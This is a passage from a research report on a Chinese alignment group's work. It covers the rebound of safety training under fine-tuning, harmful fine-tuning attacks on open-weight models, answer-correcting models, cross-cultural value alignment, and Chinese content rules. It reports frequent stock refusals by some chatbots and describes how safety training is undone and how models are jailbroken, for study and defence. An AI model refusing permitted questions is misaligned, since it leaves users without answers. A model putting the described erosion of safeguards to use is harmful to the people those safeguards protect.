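Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested rebound on newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. After training on safe answers and then on unsafe ones from BeaverTails, the models quickly fell back to their original level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted. This supports rebound itself better than the claim that deeper alignment speeds it up. Models that had learned to give harmful advice also recovered within a few steps of training on good advice, so rebound can move a model away from harm as well as towards it.

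Huang and colleagues put more weight on how varied the training data are. In the simplest case of their theory, where answers are one word long, the pull away from alignment is the probability of an aligned answer multiplied by the sum of the squares of each different answer's share of the aligned answers. If 90% of answers are aligned and all of those are identical, the pull is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the aligned answers are spread evenly over ten different words, it is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1² = 0.09. A similar term for the unaligned answers pulls the other way.

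Their experiments fit this account. Models that had learned a single fixed refusal lost safety faster than models that had learned refusals in many styles, even when the later training data were ordinary instructions. The elasticity theorem can't capture this difference because it assumes that every dataset has the same distribution. The finding also suggests that using more varied safety data would be a fairly easy way to make safety training last longer.

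The return to earlier behaviour is incomplete, too. Huang and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B models whose safety had fallen back to the starting level and measured the probability they still assigned to the safe answers from the first stage. In one run, the average probability per token of those answers was about 25% in the original model and about 35% after 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal. Models that had received more safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. Elasticity is compatible with these remaining effects but doesn't explain them on its own.

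Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested directly for drift towards pre-training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly each would change the model's weights. Training on the fifth of the dataset with the strongest effect raised the share of successful attacks on Qwen from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on examples near the middle raised it only to 5.8%. The Qwen model trained on the strongest fifth also made predictions closer to those of the pre-trained model (a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.18, on a standard measure). Llama showed the same pattern.

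This is some of the best evidence for a pull towards pre-training, but Bach and colleagues call their support for the mechanism preliminary. The strongest examples tended to require very short answers, unlike a chatbot's usual wordy style, so some of the damage may come from the change of format. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because equally large selections do very different amounts of harm.

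### Open-weight models

Whichever explanation is right, anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so a safety test of the released version doesn't establish how a modified version will behave. Ji and colleagues warn that cheap ways of reversing alignment would shift the balance towards attackers. They suggest removing harmful material before pre-training, which is expensive, and developing alignment methods that go deeper.

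Such methods have a poor record so far. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit used to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, cites evidence that even the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when other teams attack them, although developers of defences often report thousands or tens of thousands. Model developers should therefore make serious attempts to undo a model's safety training and test the result before release, because they can't recall the weights afterwards.

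### Aligner: correcting the answer

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and correct its answers. The group built a tool for this a few months before the elasticity study, mainly to make alignment cheaper and to improve models whose weights are not public. In *Aligner* (NeurIPS 2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues trained a small separate model to read a question and another model's answer, then write a better answer. If the original answer is good enough, Aligner can copy it.

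The researchers collected about 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. People wrote about 27% of the corrections. Aligner first practised copying answers unchanged and then learned from some 50,000 examples of a question, an answer and its correction. For each example, the training penalty is

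−log P(correction | question, original answer)

so Aligner learns to make the correction likely once it has seen the original. It needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. By the group's estimate, aligning a 70-billion-parameter model with RLHF takes 22.5 times the training resources of a 7-billion-parameter Aligner.

Ji and colleagues tested one such Aligner on 11 models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared answers before and after correction, and the score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. With 50 wins, 25 losses and 25 draws, for example, the score is +25. These are some of the results on two sets of harmful questions:

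| Model corrected | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9 | +47.0 | +38.2 | +70.7 |
| Claude 2 | +58.4 | +30.3 | +69.4 | +42.1 |
| GPT-4 | +18.6 | +25.8 | +16.3 | +28.0 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2 | +2.4 | −6.6 | +4.1 |
| Average of all 11 | +27.6 | +21.2 | +16.1 | +26.4 |

The gains average 21.9 points for helpfulness and 23.8 for harmlessness across both sets. The paper's summary gives 68.9 for helpfulness, which matches the average for two easier tasks, sympathetic conversation and summarising dialogues.

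Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, improved most in harmlessness, while Llama2-70B-Chat, which was already cautious, improved little. Some of the helpfulness gains may reflect a preference for longer answers, since correction more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers. But correction shortened the Llama 2 models' answers, and human judges in a blind comparison broadly agreed with GPT-4.

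A small corrector helps less when a task requires knowledge or reasoning it lacks. On a test of school mathematics, the same Aligner improved Llama2-7B-Chat by 12.83% but GPT-4 by only 0.11%. These models all date from 2023 or earlier. The result raises doubts about whether a much weaker model could find subtle errors in the work of today's strongest models.

Correcting each answer also takes extra time and computing power, and Ji and colleagues left long conversations to future work. *Stream Aligner* (2025) instead corrects an answer one sentence at a time, using the question and the text so far.

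*Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios* (Meng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version of Aligner, a 2-billion-parameter corrector trained on 267,524 anonymised patient records from 21 hospital departments. Across eight models, it improved helpfulness by an average of 27% to 41% on three medical datasets, and harmlessness by 11% and 17% on two general ones. Reward and cost models produced these scores. Meng and colleagues ran no clinical trials, so the results don't establish that the corrected advice is safe for patients.

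Correcting a model's output has one clear advantage in durability over changing the model itself, because retraining the main model for a new task leaves the corrector's weights untouched. The results for Alpaca-7B suggest that a corrector can help even when the model behind it is unsafe, although win rates don't measure how many corrected answers were still harmful. But the protection lasts only while someone runs the corrector. A company that offers a model over the internet can require the corrector, but a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. The corrector is itself a fine-tuned language model, so anyone able to retrain it could probably weaken it too.

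## Whose values: value alignment and the group's role in China

Safe RLHF and Aligner both learn what counts as harmful from the people who label or correct their training data. About 70 people with similar backgrounds labelled the BeaverTails dataset, and a different 70 might have judged harm differently. Value alignment is about this choice of which moral, social and cultural values a system should follow.

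The group's survey covers this question under ethicality, the RICE aim that a system should respect society's norms and values. It describes two main ways to check whether a system does so. Researchers can put moral questions to a model and compare its answers with people's, or they can place it in a simulated situation, such as a text adventure in which lying is rewarded, and observe what it does. Both methods need a standard for judging the results, and a society whose members disagree about abortion or religion has no single standard.

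### Negotiating between cultures

Language models tend to favour the views of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (ACL, July 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues try to remedy this by having models that represent different cultures negotiate with each other. They define a consensus as a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own position. Their earlier preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), describes the method in detail.

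The players are two fine-tuned models, each representing one country. The researchers chose eight countries (China, Denmark, Iraq, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Thailand and the United States) to stand for eight cultural regions. They took the countries' values from the World Values Survey, which covers more than 120 societies. For each survey question, a language model wrote question-and-answer pairs in the same proportions as the real responses. If 60% of a country's respondents gave a certain answer, six of every ten pairs expressed that view. This produced about 150,000 pairs for fine-tuning.

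The method keeps minority opinions in the training data, but the negotiation instructions partly undo this by giving each model a single set of beliefs. For example, the model for English-speaking culture must treat individual liberty as the foundation of society and reject unquestioning obedience to authority.

Each side begins with a few guidelines on a contested topic and divides its emphasis among them with weights that add up to 1. A new guideline earns

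payoff = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is the guideline's similarity to the side's original position, and acceptance is its average similarity to the other side's current guidelines. Novelty is 1 minus the guideline's highest similarity to any of the side's earlier proposals. A separate model measures similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest score.

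Suppose a side's only earlier proposal is its original position, and its new proposal has a similarity of 0.8 to that position and 0.6 to the other side's guidelines. The new proposal scores 4 + 3 + 0.4 = 7.4. With the two similarities reversed, it would score 3 + 4 + 0.8 = 7.8. The proposal closer to the other side scores higher because moving away from the original position also counts as novelty. Yet under the written instructions, the models should put their own core values first and the other side's acceptance second.

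The number of possible guidelines is almost unlimited, so the researchers add them gradually with a method called Policy-Space Response Oracles. A program calculates the equilibrium weights for the guidelines proposed so far. Each model then analyses the other's position and writes several new guidelines, and the one with the highest expected payoff joins the list if it improves on the current result. The process ends when neither model can find an improvement. The result is an equilibrium only among the guidelines that the models produced.

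Zhang and colleagues claim theoretical guarantees of fairness, but a Nash equilibrium need not be fair or even desirable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who each follow their own interest reach an equilibrium that leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated with each other. Any fairness in the negotiation has to come from the payoffs, which reward similar text. "The state should ban abortion" and "The state should not ban abortion" differ by only one word, so their similarity score can easily be high even though they express opposite views.

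The preprint's experiments used 457 contested questions and seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries. The researchers compared negotiation with two simpler procedures. In "consultancy", each model revises its answer once after considering the other culture's needs, and in "debate", the models argue over several rounds. On the main measure of acceptance, negotiation averaged 83.88%, consultancy 38.87% and debate 41.00%. For the United States–China pair, the figures were 77.24%, 18.87% and 22.52%.

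These percentages are hard to interpret. The measure uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. It takes each model's perplexity on the other's answers and compares the gap between the two figures before and after the negotiation. The preprint's formula divides the final gap by the initial one, which would make a low score good, but the researchers treat a high score as good. The percentages presumably show how much the gap shrank. But the gap is also zero when both models assign equally low probabilities to each other's answers, so a high score doesn't prove that either side would accept the other's view.

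Another measure is the share of ten basic values, such as tradition and achievement, that stay the same between a model's first and final answers. Negotiation preserved 56.43% of them, modestly more than the alternatives, which preserved about 50%.

The fairness comparison is more informative. In the researchers' plot of outcomes for the United States and Thailand, the negotiated positions lay roughly halfway between the two starting points, while debate drifted towards the American one. This is a warning for anyone who lets models debate moral questions, because an open exchange between two models can restore the bias of their pre-training.

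But a position halfway between two others isn't necessarily neutral. In one negotiation between the English-speaking and African-Islamic models, both ended up giving the most weight to respect for sovereignty (0.62 and 0.61) and human rights second. Putting sovereignty ahead of human rights is one side of a long dispute in international politics. When the researchers fine-tuned a pair of models on negotiation data, both also moved towards traditional values, although a compromise between a more traditional culture and a more secular one should move them in opposite directions.

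The published version adds large-scale studies with human participants and tests on more kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced cultural distances by up to 95.53%. A reduction that large isn't obviously desirable, because two models that are almost identical can no longer represent two cultures.

### Moral change and fair samples

Surveys record values at one moment, a limitation that the preprint acknowledges. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address how values change over time. They fear that AI could lock in today's moral mistakes, because a model trained on current opinions can reinforce those opinions in its users, whose judgements then train the next model. A model trained on the opinions of 1800, for example, might have helped to preserve slavery.

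The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century, nearly all in English. They made a smaller and a larger model for each of the nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. They summarized each model's moral outlook in 19 scores, based on its answers to 5,104 questions. In one task, an AI system has to keep up with values as they change across the centuries, and in another it has to anticipate later values. A third task simulates feedback by also fine-tuning the model that stands in for people on the AI system's answers.

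The simplest approach realigns the system in every century. The alternative projects past trends forward and trains the system on the forecast. With RLHF, forecasting scored higher at anticipating later values, 29.5 against 23.3. With direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, realignment scored slightly higher, 31.7 against 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

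The researchers also describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but the scores for anticipation and feedback reward closeness to later centuries, which in effect treats later values as better. They concede that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent. The group's own elasticity study suggests one reason, which is that Llama 3 had already learned from a vast amount of modern text.

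Even at a single moment, developers can ask only some people about some issues. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats preference data as a sample from a population and calculates how large it must be. Tianyi Qiu, one of the survey's lead authors, wrote this paper at the University of California, Berkeley, so it belongs to the group's wider circle more than to the group itself. For yes-or-no issues, the sample is large enough if

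number of judgements ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted risk of exceeding it, and c is a constant. V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexibly the system's policy can fit different combinations of answers. Halving the permitted error requires slightly more than four times as many judgements, and a more flexible system also requires more judgements.

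The guarantee requires a random sample of the population. More labels from the same BeaverTails annotators would measure their views more precisely but wouldn't make the sample more representative.

Even with a perfect sample, majority voting can fail to rank three or more options consistently. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such problem, and Qiu extends the result to samples. No method can always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to the others, and settle on a stable result as the sample grows. Developers have to give up one of these conditions, and choosing which one is a value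 judgement.

### Baichuan 2 and China's content rules

Chinese developers have put some of the group's work into practice. The Berggruen Institute's profile of Yang credits him with a "leadership role" in alignment and open-source work on the models Baichuan 2, Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI, but gives no details.

Baichuan 2 comes from the Chinese company Baichuan. Its technical report, *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), lists its authors alphabetically, beginning with Aiyuan Yang. Seven of them are from Peking University, including Yaodong Yang, Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai. The group therefore took part, but the report doesn't name who led the alignment work.

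The safety training also differed from Safe RLHF. Ten experts guided 50 outsourced annotators, who produced 200,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The developers then trained the chatbot with a single reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, the combination that Safe RLHF was designed to avoid. The group's influence is clearer in the testing, because the developers built a test set of 70,000 prompts inspired by BeaverTails.

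On this test, the larger Baichuan 2 chatbot averaged 97.50%, compared with 92.25% for the similarly sized Llama 2 chatbot from Meta. Almost all of the difference comes from one of the seven categories, "sensitive topics", where Baichuan 2 scored 87.10% and Llama 2 scored 53.40%. In the other six, both chatbots averaged about 99%. The overall ranking therefore depends largely on what the developers considered a safe answer to a sensitive question.

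In mainland China, the government sets some of the values that generative AI services must follow. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also prohibit violent content, pornography and false information, and require providers to prevent discrimination. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that isn't offered to the public.

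Because of that exemption, an academic dataset doesn't have to meet the same standard as a commercial chatbot. Some of the group's harm categories, such as controversial politics and national security, overlap with the official list, but developers elsewhere use similar categories, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the group wrote them to satisfy the government.

### Hong Kong's HKGAI-V1

The connection between law and safety is explicit in Hong Kong. *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 685-billion-parameter model that the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center made by fine-tuning a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The aim was "sovereign AI", a system under local control that reflects local languages, laws and values.

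The evidence for Yang's leadership is weak here too. The four people who wrote the technical report all work in Hong Kong, and Yang's name appears only in its reference list, as a co-author of papers such as Aligner. HKUST leads the centre, and its *Annual Report 2024-2025* names Guo Yike and Xue Wei as the project's leaders. But the developers clearly relied on the group's methods, and Yang has written several papers with Guo and Sirui Han, including one on SafeLawBench, a legal test that the developers used on the model.

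The developers chose the model's values by adapting Aligner. Local annotators corrected a model's answers to questions about Hong Kong, and the developers used these corrections to train a correction model, HKValue-Aligner, which then rewrote many more answers. The pairs of original and rewritten answers served as preference data for RLHF. A limited number of human judgements therefore shaped a much larger dataset, and any bias among the annotators would spread to it too. Han and colleagues call the annotators' demographic profile a crucial design issue but don't describe it, and they concede that the annotators may not represent the full range of opinion in Hong Kong.

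One test, Beaver-zh-hk, comes from the group's own code collection and covers 14 general risks and 15 specific to Hong Kong. With GPT-4o as the judge, HKGAI-V1 scored 88.95 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.41. Another test used 300 sensitive questions written by people. Human evaluators sorted the answers of three chatbots, including Moonshot AI's Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, into safe answers, stock refusals and unsafe answers. The figures below are the percentages for each category, in that order.

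| Type of question | HKGAI-V1 | Kimi | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive issues in Hong Kong | 79 / 4 / 17 | 53 / 42 / 5 | 10.7 / 0.6 / 88.7 |
| Attacks through instructions | 68 / 15.5 / 16.5 | 65 / 29 / 6 | 63 / 29 / 8 |
| Typical safety scenarios | 82 / 18 / 0 | 83 / 17 / 0 | 91 / 8 / 1 |

A safe answer had to be ethical and neutral and comply with the laws of both mainland China and Hong Kong, while "controversial" answers counted as unsafe. An accurate but critical answer about a political event could therefore fail. ChatGPT's 88.7% probably reflects this definition more than danger to users, since ChatGPT gave the most safe answers in the typical scenarios.

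HKGAI-V1 also gave more unsafe answers than Kimi on Hong Kong issues, because Kimi refused so often. The developers had made fewer refusals one aim of HKGAI-V1. On another set of 100 sensitive questions, DeepSeek-V3 refused to answer 56% and HKGAI-V1 refused 13%. When HKGAI-V1 could look up information, it refused none.

HKGAI-V1 did worst on attacks through instructions, giving unsafe answers more than twice as often as either of the other models. Han and colleagues suggest that training on regional values may have created new vulnerabilities. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hong Kong's innovation minister, Sun Dong, that the model ranked first in the world for safety. Sun cited an undisclosed report, according to Yau's *South China Morning Post* article, *Hong Kong’s DeepSeek-powered AI tool ranks first in world for safety*. The model's safety matters in practice because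 about 20,000 government officers were already using the centre's applications by the time of the technical report.

For the next version, the developers plan an independent oversight board and a written "constitution" based on Hong Kong's Basic Law, legal precedents and social norms. Publishing the constitution would make the model's values easier to dispute than when they come from annotators' unpublished judgements, though someone would still have to decide which norms to include.

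### The group's standing in China

Peking University claims that the team's alignment research leads the industry "in theory" and has outstanding practical value. The claim comes from a promotional page for the university's LLM Safety Alignment Center in Shanghai, where Yang is chief scientist, so it needs independent support.

Yang's page in the ACL Anthology lists seven papers from ACL 2026, four in the main conference and three in its secondary "Findings" series. One of them, SafeMT, came from a collaboration with the Hong Kong team and covers longer conversations, whereas Safe RLHF dealt only with single exchanges. SafeMT tested 17 models that handle images as well as text and found that attacks succeeded more often as harmful conversations grew longer.

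Yang's most significant award for alignment research is the 2025 ACL award for the elasticity study. Several of his other honours are for work outside alignment, including a 2020 award from a robotics conference and his team's win in a 2022 dexterous manipulation competition.

Use by other teams is better evidence of the group's influence. Baichuan's developers modelled a test on BeaverTails, the Hong Kong centre built its value training around Aligner, and critics of Safe RLHF worked with the group's released models and data.

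Other Chinese institutions are also active in the field. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University created Flames, a test of Chinese models' values that the Hong Kong developers used alongside the group's own. A team at Tsinghua University built SafetyBench, a large set of safety questions in Chinese and English. Companies are entering the field too. ByteDance's Seed research division announced an alignment department in October 2026. The evidence supports calling PKU-Alignment one of China's leading academic alignment groups, but not ranking it first.

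Yang's institutional positions add to the group's influence. The Berggruen profile lists him as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Peking University's page lists him as executive director of the university's Center for AI Safety and Governance. He has also taken this work abroad, for instance through the Singapore Conference on AI.

Yang has ties to industry, although neither page lists a current company post. According to the university, his research funding exceeds 30 million yuan and comes from national and city science bodies and from laboratories that universities run jointly with companies. The university also promotes the Shanghai centre as a source of technology for businesses in finance, health care and education.
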